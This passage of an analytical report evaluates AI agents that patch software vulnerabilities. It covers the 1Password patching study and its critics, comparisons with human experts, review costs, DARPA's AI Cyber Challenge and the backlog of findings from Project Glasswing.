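| Doesn't fix the flaw and adds a new one | 2.2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% in most headlines, apart from rounding. The failures resemble those in other studies. According to the Japanese news report *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), the models tended to block the route shown by the reproduction test but miss a neighbouring route with the same defect. They also overlooked related code in other files.

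Some of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, for the Spring AI flaw, both models often neutralised selected characters in the user's input before it reached an unsafe component that evaluates expressions. A correct fix replaces that component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows had this kind of weakness.

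Removing a third of the clean fixes leaves about 17% of all patches, which matches the figure on the lab's own web page, 1Password's *When AI patches vulnerabilities, what can go wrong?* In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet instead gives the figure as 17% of the clean fixes, which would be only about 4% of all patches and doesn't fit the other numbers.

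### The effect of good and bad guidance

| Information in the prompt | Clean fixes |
|---|---|
| Correct information about the flaw and the fix, checked in advance | 31% |
| No guidance on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% |
| Wrong information about the root cause or the direction of the fix | 15% |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% |

The figures for no guidance and for a plausible wrong fix come from 山下, and the other two come from 1Password. Correct guidance helped a little, while a convincing wrong suggestion cut the success rate by more than two thirds. Sometimes an agent followed the prompt even after its own tool calls had returned information that contradicted it. In the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, pointing a model at the wrong lines did much less harm. Telling a model to make the wrong repair may be worse than telling it to look in the wrong place, though the two studies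 used different models and flaws.

The benefit of correct guidance is less certain than the table suggests. Davi Ottenheimer's critique on flyingpenguin, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, cites the original paper for a fall from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. 1Password reports a similar 15% for wrong guidance, but only 31% for correct guidance. The 65.0% figure may cover a narrower set of prompts or flaws, but 1Password's summary doesn't mention it.

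That summary also averages over the three modes of working, so it doesn't show whether agents that could revise their patches with a validator did better than agents that wrote them in one attempt.

### Objections to the test

On 15 September the security company Trail of Bits published a rebuttal, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, the company complained that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix, that others prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings.

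The complaint about the prompts is strong if readers take 26.0% as a measure of ability. An agent forbidden to test its patch can't find out that the patch failed, and few competent teams would impose such a rule. But the researchers wanted to simulate how developers might really use these tools, including their mistakes, and bad prompts belong in a test with that purpose. The average depends on the mix of good and bad prompts, and it is still unclear how often real developers give instructions this bad.

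The reasoning settings probably matter less. The defaults were medium effort for ChatGPT 5.5 and high effort for Opus 4.8. Even at medium effort, Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of PatchBench under strict checks when Shen and colleagues ran it in Claude Code. The flaws, the prompts or the grading probably better explain its much lower success in this study.

flyingpenguin concentrates on the grading. If models have blind spots when they write patches, they may have the same ones when they grade them. The researchers compared the automatic grades with their own and found that the two agreed 65.9% of the time. That is poor, although the agreement over all patches could be higher if the researchers mainly reviewed cases on which the two models had disagreed.

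The graders used the maintainers' fix as the answer key, but the fix supplied for Copy Fail had an off-by-one error that the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. When the patches were compared with the corrected code, 248 of 783 had the same error, and the graders had caught only 24. Counting the rest would raise the share of all patches that add a new flaw from 4.5% to roughly 8%. In the Chrome case, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

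Both errors made the models look better than they were. They are good reasons to distrust the precise figures, but not to think that the true share of clean fixes was higher than 26%. The graders may also have rejected good patches, and the known errors don't show how often that happened.

flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation because the researchers knew about these problems and published the headline figures unchanged. The post is openly hostile, and part of it concerns an unrelated quarrel with the company. Its details about the grading are useful all the same, and they come from the paper itself. The researchers had disclosed the errors there, which weakens the charge of deception, but 1Password's publicity left them out.

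The study also lacks a human baseline. The paper argues that AI patches may waste reviewers' time, since judging a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. That may be true of hard flaws, but the study did not measure how long experts took to review these patches or write their own, or how often their own patches were correct. The maintainers' first fixes for two flaws discussed in the dispute, including Copy Fail, were faulty. An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation, but 1Password acknowledges that these figures exclude the work of confirming that a patch is correct.

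In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticises the study's scholarship. The study claims that there is very little prior work in its area, cites only 19 sources and does not mention Meta's AutoPatchBench. It also calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". These faults are a reason to read the study's broader claims with care, but they do not affect whether a particular patch works.

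### Why 86% and 26% can both be right

Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit supplied with the task. This count leaves out cases in which the agent seemed to have used the official fix. The 86% and 1Password's 26.0% measure different things, so the first figure does not refute the second.

Like any PoC check, this one accepts patches that fix only a symptom, such as those that neutralise a few characters in Spring AI's input. Every correct patch should pass, so if the exploit test worked properly, at most 86% of the patches in this set are correct, and the true share could be far lower. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself made clear that the figure is far too high as a measure of repair.

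To count towards the 26.0%, a patch had to close every known route to the flaw without adding another or wrongly changing the program's behaviour. On PatchBench, two similar measures were 41 percentage points apart for Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The two figures in the 1Password dispute are also based on different sets of patches, since 3,067 is about half of 6,080.

The 86% is more comparable to 46.1%, the share of patches that fixed the flaw without adding a new one, whether or not they changed other behaviour. Much of the remaining gap could be patches that stop the supplied exploit but leave the flaw exploitable in another way, and some could be grading error. Testing the patches with more inputs would help to separate the two, and anyone can do this because 1Password has published all 6,480 patches.

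Press reports mixed up these measures. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave the success rate as 47% and defined success as a full fix with no new problems. But 47% is close to the 46.1% figure, which includes patches that break legitimate behaviour.

### 1Password's revision and the interests involved

On 26 October, 1Password published a revised version of the paper. The title, which had referred to "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches" in general, is now *LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* The narrower title addresses the complaint that readers were applying the result to all vulnerabilities. The company's summary now has a title about the quality of information and a statement near the top that the average includes prompts of mixed correctness. According to a note, Hoodlet is an author of the August paper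 but not of the October updates.

The headline percentages haven't changed. In its reply, 1Password describes the tests as a first phase that modelled plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings, cost limits and wrong guidance. It accepts that those constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and says stronger verification is the next thing to test. Anthropic, which 1Password asked for comment, also recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, and having experts do the final review.

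1Password's account of what the team expected differs from the paper's. In August, the researchers wrote that they had expected models to leave a flaw unfixed or add a new one more than 30% of the time. 1Password wrote in its summary that the team expected a success rate above 67%. The results are consistent with the August prediction but fall far short of the success rate in the summary.

Both sides had reasons to care about the outcome. 1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch its research unit. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a programme that repairs open-source software (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the 1Password paper criticises two of the programme's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, says it was also the previous employer of all three of the paper's authors. None of this makes either side's figures wrong, and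 outsiders can check many of them against the published patches.

### What the average measures

The 26.0% is an average over a set of prompts that the researchers deliberately made imperfect, so it understates the best an agent can do. The average depends on the share of wrong prompts, and with only correct ones it would have been about 31%. Even 31% isn't an upper limit, because it comes from default settings and from two models that already had stronger successors. CyberScoop pointed out in August that the study had not tested GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos.

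The large number of patches also makes the result look more precise than it is. All 6,080 concern the same six flaws, and 1Password reports that the share of clean fixes varied considerably among them. Each flaw contributes about a sixth of the total, so replacing one that the models never fixed with one that they always fixed would raise the average by about 17 percentage points. The researchers also chose flaws with complicated fixes, so the result can't be used as an estimate for everyday vulnerabilities. The evidence therefore falls well short of supporting the paper's conclusion that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws.

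The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because the flaws, models and graders were the same throughout. Grading errors could change the size of the drop from 24.7% to 7.4%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. On hard flaws like these, a developer who is only guessing at the right fix would probably get better patches by leaving the guess out of the prompt.

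## How agents compare with human experts

No published study appears to have tested patching agents and human experts under the same conditions. Like the 1Password study, the main patching benchmarks have no human baseline, so an agent's score of 60% might be far below what a good engineer would score, or above it.

An equal test would have to meet these conditions:

- Both sides patch the same flaws, and neither has seen the fixes.
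- Both get the same information and tools. If the agent receives a PoC, a sanitizer report and a project that already builds, the experts do too.
- Both get comparable time, or the researchers report results at several limits. A cap of $5 on model use has no obvious human equivalent.
- The researchers state how much experience the experts have, both in security and with the program in question.
- The graders don't know who wrote each patch.

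Reviewers can grade patches blind, as they did when they compared Codex with Kumushi without knowing which agent had written which patch. Researchers could add human patches to such a comparison, but they would first have to strip out comments and formatting, which might reveal the author.

"Expert" can also mean people with different knowledge. A maintainer knows what the program is supposed to do. A security specialist knows how attackers exploit a type of flaw but may never have seen the project, and an ordinary developer may lack both kinds of knowledge. In the PHP case, an outside specialist could easily have written the defensive patch that breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, because it looks safe to anyone who doesn't know that PHP allows such calls. With Log4j2, understanding the attack mattered more. An agent could do better than most developers and worse than most maintainers, and a single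 "human" score would hide that difference.

The SCRIBE experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, since people and models both patched programs without source code. Both groups always succeeded with the tool and rarely or never without it, so the results don't show which group is better at patching.

### Why benchmarks can't supply the human score

A benchmark built from old flaws has a human fix for every task. Le and colleagues accepted a flaw only if the maintainers' fix built, stopped the PoC, and passed the regression tests and the maintainers' test. They repaired or dropped any case that failed one of these checks, so the maintainers score 100% by construction.

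Another expert, working alone from the bug report, might well fail some of the same tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 flaws, and that 7 of the maintainers' fixes are incomplete in ways their own tests don't detect. The other expert gets 10 wrong. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Maintainers | Another expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and passes the test | 93 | 70 |
| Correct, but the test expects a different design | 0 | 20 |
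| Wrong, but passes the test | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong, and fails the test | 0 | 8 |
| **Score** | **100%** | **72%** |

In this hypothetical comparison, the maintainers write 93 correct patches and another expert writes 90, yet their scores are 28 points apart. Claude Opus 4.7 actually scored 60.7% on the maintainers' tests, which would put it 39 points behind the maintainers but only 11 behind the other expert. How a real second expert would score is unknown.

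PatchBench has the same limitation in a less obvious form. Shen and colleagues don't test patches on inputs that crash both the vulnerable program and the one with the reference patch. If the reference patch fixes only part of the flaw, the inputs that would reveal this are excluded.

These benchmarks also favour the humans because they include a flaw only if somebody has a fix for it. They therefore contain no flaw that an agent could repair and people couldn't. PatchBench has 213 tasks, including 67 that none of the 11 agents solved, but an expert might not have solved those 67 under the same conditions either. The original developers had no $5 limit, and the researchers who wrote the reference patches started from the developers' fixes.

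*Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates AI systems by the share of their results that hold up. A system counts as "expert" if this share matches a published rate for experts, or reaches about 90% where no such rate exists. By this standard, patching reached expert level around September 2026 in systems open to selected partners. Part of the evidence is that only 0.53% of fixes made with OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair system for partner companies, were later rolled back. Publicly available models get a lower rating, meaning that most of their patches hold up but each is still worth checking.

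The 0.53% is encouraging, but it isn't a comparison with people. Engineers roll back a fix when they notice that it causes trouble, but a patch that fixes only the symptom can go unnoticed for a long time. The rating also covers only the patches that a system delivers, so a system that gave up on every difficult flaw could still be rated expert.

### An experiment with and without an assistant

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) planned the most relevant controlled experiment, in which 60 freelance developers would repair vulnerabilities with and without a chat assistant. They expected the assistant to save time but lead to more "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the program insecure.

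Each developer gets two practice tasks and four that count. Half the developers have the assistant for two of those four, and the other half have it for the other two. Every developer therefore works both with and without the assistant, and every task is attempted both ways, so differences in skill shouldn't distort the result much. Each task is a single Python file from an open-source project, with a 30-minute limit. The instructions explain what the code should do but not what is wrong with it or where.

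Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When they submit a patch, hidden tests run other attacks on the same flaw. The researchers checked beforehand that correct patches pass these tests and the vulnerable code fails them.

The paper's results come from a small pilot with eight doctoral students, who had basic to intermediate Python experience and 20 minutes per task. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

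| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

Both fake fixes came from the group without the assistant, contrary to the researchers' prediction. With only two cases, chance alone would produce this result about one time in four.

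The assistant's effect on time is also less clear than the averages suggest. If each timed-out attempt counted as 20 minutes, people who finished averaged about 9 minutes with the assistant and 14 without. But more people ran out of time with it. The assistant may speed up attempts that go well and help little with the rest, though 16 attempts per condition are too few to tell.

Even the full study won't compare agents with experts. It deliberately recruits general developers, and its assistants are free chat models that receive only what the participant pastes in. Much of the design would still suit such a comparison, especially the hidden tests. The researchers wrote them, so neither agents nor experts would be judged by their own tests.

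In the pilot, one participant used a language model on their own computer instead of the approved assistant. For the main study, the researchers disabled copying and pasting during the unassisted tasks, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee a baseline free of AI. Researchers testing experts would have the same difficulty, and would also have to decide whether to ban the AI tools that many experts now use at work.

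### Contests between people and agents

People and agents often work on the same problems in hacking contests, but they rarely have to repair anything. Most of these contests are capture-the-flag (CTF) events, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text.

Neither side is clearly ahead in recent results. The Korean news report *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) says an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026. A month later, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams with AI help solved challenges faster on the training platform Hack The Box, but the top human team solved more.

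*Cybersecurity AI* (Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, 2025) goes further and calls puzzle contests a solved game for well-built agents, but its own results are more mixed. In one contest with 8,129 teams, its agent was 22nd after three hours but 859th in the final ranking. The paper lists a running time of three hours, so human teams probably overtook the agent after it had stopped. Ranking teams early can make an agent look much better than people who need longer but solve more.

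The agent finished first in a final ranking only once, at Neurogrid, a contest that *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes as AI-only. That study compared four agents with human teams on the same capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, giving both the same descriptions and files. The agents used models that the people also had access to. A patching comparison would need the same controls, but these challenges were puzzles rather than vulnerabilities in real software.

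Attack-and-defence contests are closer to real patching because teams have to find and repair flaws in their own systems and keep those systems running while attacking their opponents. In *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), agents using Claude Sonnet 4 played 23 such matches against each other. The defending agents patched a vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers gained access to the opposing system in 28.3%. This apparent advantage for defence changed when the defenders also had to keep the service available and stop the attack completely. Neither these matches nor the AI Cyber Challenge included human competitors.

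Mayhem, an automated system, competed against human teams in this kind of contest at DEF CON in 2016 and finished last. It used no language model, so its result has little bearing on current agents. No published contest seems to have had language-model agents and human teams defending the same systems.

### How often human fixes are wrong

Human fixes are an imperfect standard. Lbath and colleagues report that about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes studied by Li and Paxson (2017) failed to remove the vulnerability completely. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, a study of all kinds of bugs in operating systems, Yin and colleagues (2011) estimated that between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of those wrong fixes. Knowing the code may therefore matter, although that figure doesn't show how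 often such developers get a fix right.

The faulty fixes that Shen and colleagues discarded while building PatchBench may be weaker evidence of developers' skill. The developer who wrote the Skia change, for example, may not have meant it to fix the flaw.

In the 1Password dispute, flyingpenguin cites two more faulty fixes by human maintainers. One is the Linux maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail. The other is for the web server freenginx, whose maintainers chose their own fix over a patch from Trail of Bits. Their fix allowed a client to crash the server. These examples show that even maintainers' fixes need checking, but two fixes singled out in a dispute can't establish a human success rate, which flyingpenguin puts at zero out of two.

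The Copy Fail case also allows a rare comparison of agents and maintainers on the same flaw. About two thirds of the agents' patches avoided the maintainers' mistake, though many may have been wrong in other ways.

The 7% figure for human fixes is not directly comparable with Codex's 41% failure rate on PatchBench. The human figure covers fixes that projects had adopted, often after review by colleagues, while Codex's covers first attempts at unusually difficult flaws. A maintainer's first draft may be wrong far more often than the version the project accepts. A fair comparison would use first drafts from both, or put both through the same review.

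A patch can also add a new vulnerability. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared patches for the same ordinary software bugs from SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability. They confirmed 2 new vulnerabilities in the developers' patches and 9 in Llama 3.3's. Llama 3.3 is an old model and worked without an agent's tools, so the gap has little relevance to current agents.

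### Waiting time and working time

An agent can write a patch in minutes or hours, while software companies take weeks to release one. In 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix the vulnerabilities reported to them by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, according to figures cited by Shen and colleagues. Those 52 days include the time before anyone read the report, as well as discussion, testing and waiting for the next release. An engineer may have spent only a few hours of that time writing the patch, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent works hundreds of times faster than an engineer.

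More recent waiting times support the same conclusion. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reported flaws to software companies and gives the companies 120 days to fix them. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Agents became much better at writing patches toward the end of that period, but the wait hardly changed. Writing the patch is therefore probably not the main cause of delay, though companies may also have been slow to use agents.

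Waiting times also vary with the project and the kind of report. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or the flaws easier to fix, so the difference doesn't show that AI wrote the patches faster.

No timed baseline for experts patching real vulnerabilities seems to be available. OpenAI's *defense factory playbook* describes how agents at Ramp, a financial technology company, helped fix about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes. That is fast, but the example doesn't include the reviewers' hours or the time the same engineers would have needed without agents. The playbook recommends that companies measure human effort and cost.

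### The cost of review

Agents are cheap to run. The PatchBench evaluation cost less than $3 per attempt, and 45.3% of attempts succeeded, so each correct patch cost about $6. That figure excludes the cost of having people separate the correct patches from the incorrect ones. At $100 an hour, four minutes of an engineer's time for this checking would cost more than $6.

Review time therefore largely determines whether an agent saves work. Suppose an expert needs *w* hours to write a patch and a reviewer needs *r* hours to check one. If an agent tries first, the reviewer checks every patch that stops the PoC. If the agent fails, the expert writes a patch and the reviewer checks that too.

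```
p = share of the agent's patches that stop the PoC
s = share of tasks that the agent solves

Hours without an agent:        w + r
Hours if the agent tries first: p × r + (1 − s) × (w + r)

The agent saves time if:       w > (p/s − 1) × r

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on PatchBench: p = 0.972, s = 0.592
                               w > 0.64 × r
```

With these rates, Codex saves time if writing a patch takes more than about two thirds as long as reviewing one. The working hours in this table are invented:

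| Writing | Review | Total without an agent | Total if Codex tries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 5.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.2 hours |

If Mierczuk and colleagues are right that judging a patch often takes as much understanding as writing one, many difficult flaws would resemble the lower two rows. The agent would then save little time or even waste some. It could save much more time on a flaw that takes days to trace but has a short, clear fix.

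The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad patch and that the expert's own patches are correct. Neither is always true, and a bad patch that gets past review does far more harm than the time lost reading it. On the other hand, the vulnerabilities in PatchBench are harder to fix than usual, and even a failed patch may help the expert find the cause.

Better automatic checks would change the result more than cheaper models. If tests could reject all of Codex's bad patches before anyone read them, *p* would fall to 0.592, the same as *s*. Trying the agent first would then save time however long a review took, and the total in the last row would fall from 3.2 hours to 2.4.

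## From finding a flaw to a fix in use

A patch helps only once it is running on the computers that had the flaw. Before that, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write the patch, review it, release a new version of the software and install it. Patching benchmarks test only the writing of the patch. Evidence about the other five steps comes from a contest in which automated systems found and patched flaws without human help, and from projects that now send AI-found flaws to the maintainers of real software.

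### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023 and ended with a final in August 2025. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal, and seven went on to the final. According to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, the rules prohibited human interaction, and teams could not access their systems once the final had begun, even if one crashed.

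Zhang and colleagues describe how the final worked. It ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. In some challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In others, it had six hours to examine one recent change, which narrows the search considerably. The organisers supplied working build commands and the small programs that feed inputs to each project for fuzzing. For ordinary software, somebody often has to write those programs first.

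A system could earn points for a PoC, for a patch, for judging whether an alert from a code scanner was genuine, and for correctly linking submissions about the same flaw. The main rules were:

```
time factor      = 0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)
PoC              = 2 × time factor
patch            = 6 × time factor
PoC-patch link   = half of (PoC + patch), negative if the link is wrong
accuracy factor  = 1 − (1 − r)^4      r = share of accurate submissions
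```

If a system submits a PoC and a patch halfway through the time allowed and links them correctly, the time factor is 0.75. It earns 1.5 points for the PoC, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for the link, a total of 9. If only half of its submissions for that challenge are accurate, the accuracy factor of 0.94 reduces the score to 8.4. A maintainer would probably be less tolerant of receiving one useless report for every good one.

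The organisers ran functional tests on each patch and tested it against their own PoCs and those that all the teams had submitted for the flaw. That is stricter than replaying a single PoC, but Zhang and colleagues list semantic correctness as something for future contests to evaluate. A flaw counted as "patched" in the official results therefore had a patch that passed these tests but may still have been semantically incorrect.

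| Team and system | Approach | Score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | Many independent methods at once, including eight patching agents | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Fixed workflows, with mid-priced models where older tools fall short | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori, RoboDuck | Agents that list suspected flaws and work through them | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 23 simple strategies, in mostly AI-written code | 153.7 | $75,400 |
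| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 53 components covering almost every known technique | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | Traditional fuzzing, with models in a supporting role | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models in parallel or as fallbacks | 9.6 | $7,200 |

The scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the spending from Trail of Bits.

### Two sets of percentages and one price

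Reports of the final give different success rates because they count the same flaws found and patched against different totals. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, while other accounts give 86% and 68%. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* used a total of 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63 in an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

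| | Planted flaws | Found | Patched | Average time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 2 hours |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 45 minutes |
| Final, corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 45 minutes |

The seven missing flaws may have belonged to five challenges that the organisers left unscored, although DARPA doesn't say so in its note. DARPA's corrected article also mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched. They patched 43 of the 54 identified flaws, or 80%, and 68% is the share of all the planted flaws.

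These results combine all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found or patched if any one of them did so. Trail of Bits, which placed second, found 28 flaws and patched 19, so a user who ran only its system would have had less than half of the 43 patches.

The best-known figure from the final is an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a PoC, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a link between submissions, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each gives about 2,360 successful submissions. That is far more than the number of flaws, so many submissions must have concerned the same flaws.

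Dividing a team's total spending by its number of successful patches gives a better estimate of the cost of a repair. For Trail of Bits, that is $39,600 / 19, or about $2,100 per patch, including the search for flaws and everything that failed. This is still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, but it is about 14 times the usual headline figure and excludes human review.

### Crashes, timeouts and inaccurate patches

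Differences in reliability explain much of the ranking. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Atlantis kept running and built up most of its lead while its rivals were inactive. BugBuster came second for finding flaws but sixth for patching, because the component that submitted its patches had a bug. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw and then ran out of resources.

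Zhang and colleagues also tested much simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34. Claude Code and a basic repair agent, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were given a working proof of concept for each flaw and together correctly patched 36. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably throughout would have finished in the top three.

The contest systems patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could repair, but they failed on nine that at least one of those agents repaired. These failures often began in the steps before patching. Systems usually didn't try to patch a flaw they had never triggered, which is why four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unrepaired. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and in one case compiling Wireshark's 4.9 million lines of code used up most of that time. Atlantis's patching agent could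 repair that flaw when it ran alone.

Patch accuracy was 100% for Shellphish, 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, but only 32% for Theori and 23% for FuzzingBrain, which both submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. The accuracy penalty was mild, but it kept Theori out of second place. Without any penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220 and won $1.5 million more in prize money. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting and was selective about what it sent, though it may also have had easier flaws to patch.

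The systems are now dated. General coding agents have overtaken three of them on PatchBench, and agents from February 2026 did better on the flaws used in the contest. The engineering problems may last longer, since a stronger model doesn't prevent a full disk or a badly chosen timeout.

### Flaws that nobody had planted

The contest used real projects, so the systems also found flaws that the organisers didn't know about. DARPA counted 18 of these, 12 in Java and six in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Three of the 11 patches came without a PoC.

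The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. They did better than that on real Java flaws, but patched none of the six real C flaws. At an 80% success rate, the chance of failing on all six would be less than one in ten thousand. Planted C flaws may therefore be easier to patch than real ones, although crashes could also have contributed to the result. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

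After the contest, these findings had to be checked before they were reported to maintainers. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, describes how the Open Source Security Foundation brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which chose the security firm Ada Logics to check them. Its engineers reproduced 27 issues, but not all of them needed a security fix, because some projects had already changed the code and others didn't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability. For example, Apache POI, a Java library for Office files, warns users to expect any kind of exception when they open a document, so a file that only causes an exception isn't a security problem there. Woeste suggests that future systems should check their findings against a project's documentation first.

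In several cases, the engineers sent the patch the system had written with their report. Woeste doesn't say how many of those patches the maintainers used.

### From the contest to real projects

DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million for work on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000 of this, in steps of $10,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and that DARPA had awarded $830,000.

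The FuzzingBrain team has published a fuller account of its work. Its system writes fuzzing programs, and before reporting any crash, the team checks that the fault isn't in the fuzzing program. A report contains a small proof of concept, an explanation of the root cause and often a proposed patch. Team Atlanta has continued with OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on open-source projects.

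Larger companies work on a larger scale. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms check some of the findings, and the projects' maintainers decide how to respond. OpenAI supports open-source projects through Patch the Planet.

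Two other efforts try to send maintainers fewer reports. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that removes duplicate findings and sends the rest in batches. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

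| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Patches offered | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 43 | With many reports | 36 |
| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS, 2026 | 25 | 17 | – | 9 |
| Project Glasswing, open-source part, November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 | – | 629 |
| Athena, June 2026 | Over 20,000 | – | Over 2,000 | – |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, November 2026 | Thousands | 99 reports | – | – |

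A dash means there is no separate figure. For the first two programmes, "confirmed" means that maintainers accepted the flaw as real, and for Glasswing it means that an outside firm did.

The figures for fixed flaws do not show who wrote the fix. A maintainer may have merged the AI's patch, rewritten it, or used a different fix, as the maintainers of freenginx did. The table is therefore better evidence about reports that led to a repair than about patches that maintainers accepted. There is direct evidence of accepted AI patches in a few cases. An adapted version of AutoCodeRover, for example, wrote patches for flaws that OSS-Fuzz had reported but nobody had fixed, and several of those patches are now part of widely used projects.

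### Project Glasswing's backlog

Glasswing has the most detailed public record of what happens to AI-found flaws. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November, covering open-source software only:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
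| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Some delay is normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and maintainers had patched 97 (Openwall, 2026). The share patched has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch has tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

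Over those five and a half months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company has removed many duplicates from the reported total. Counting them would make the growth in the backlog look larger.

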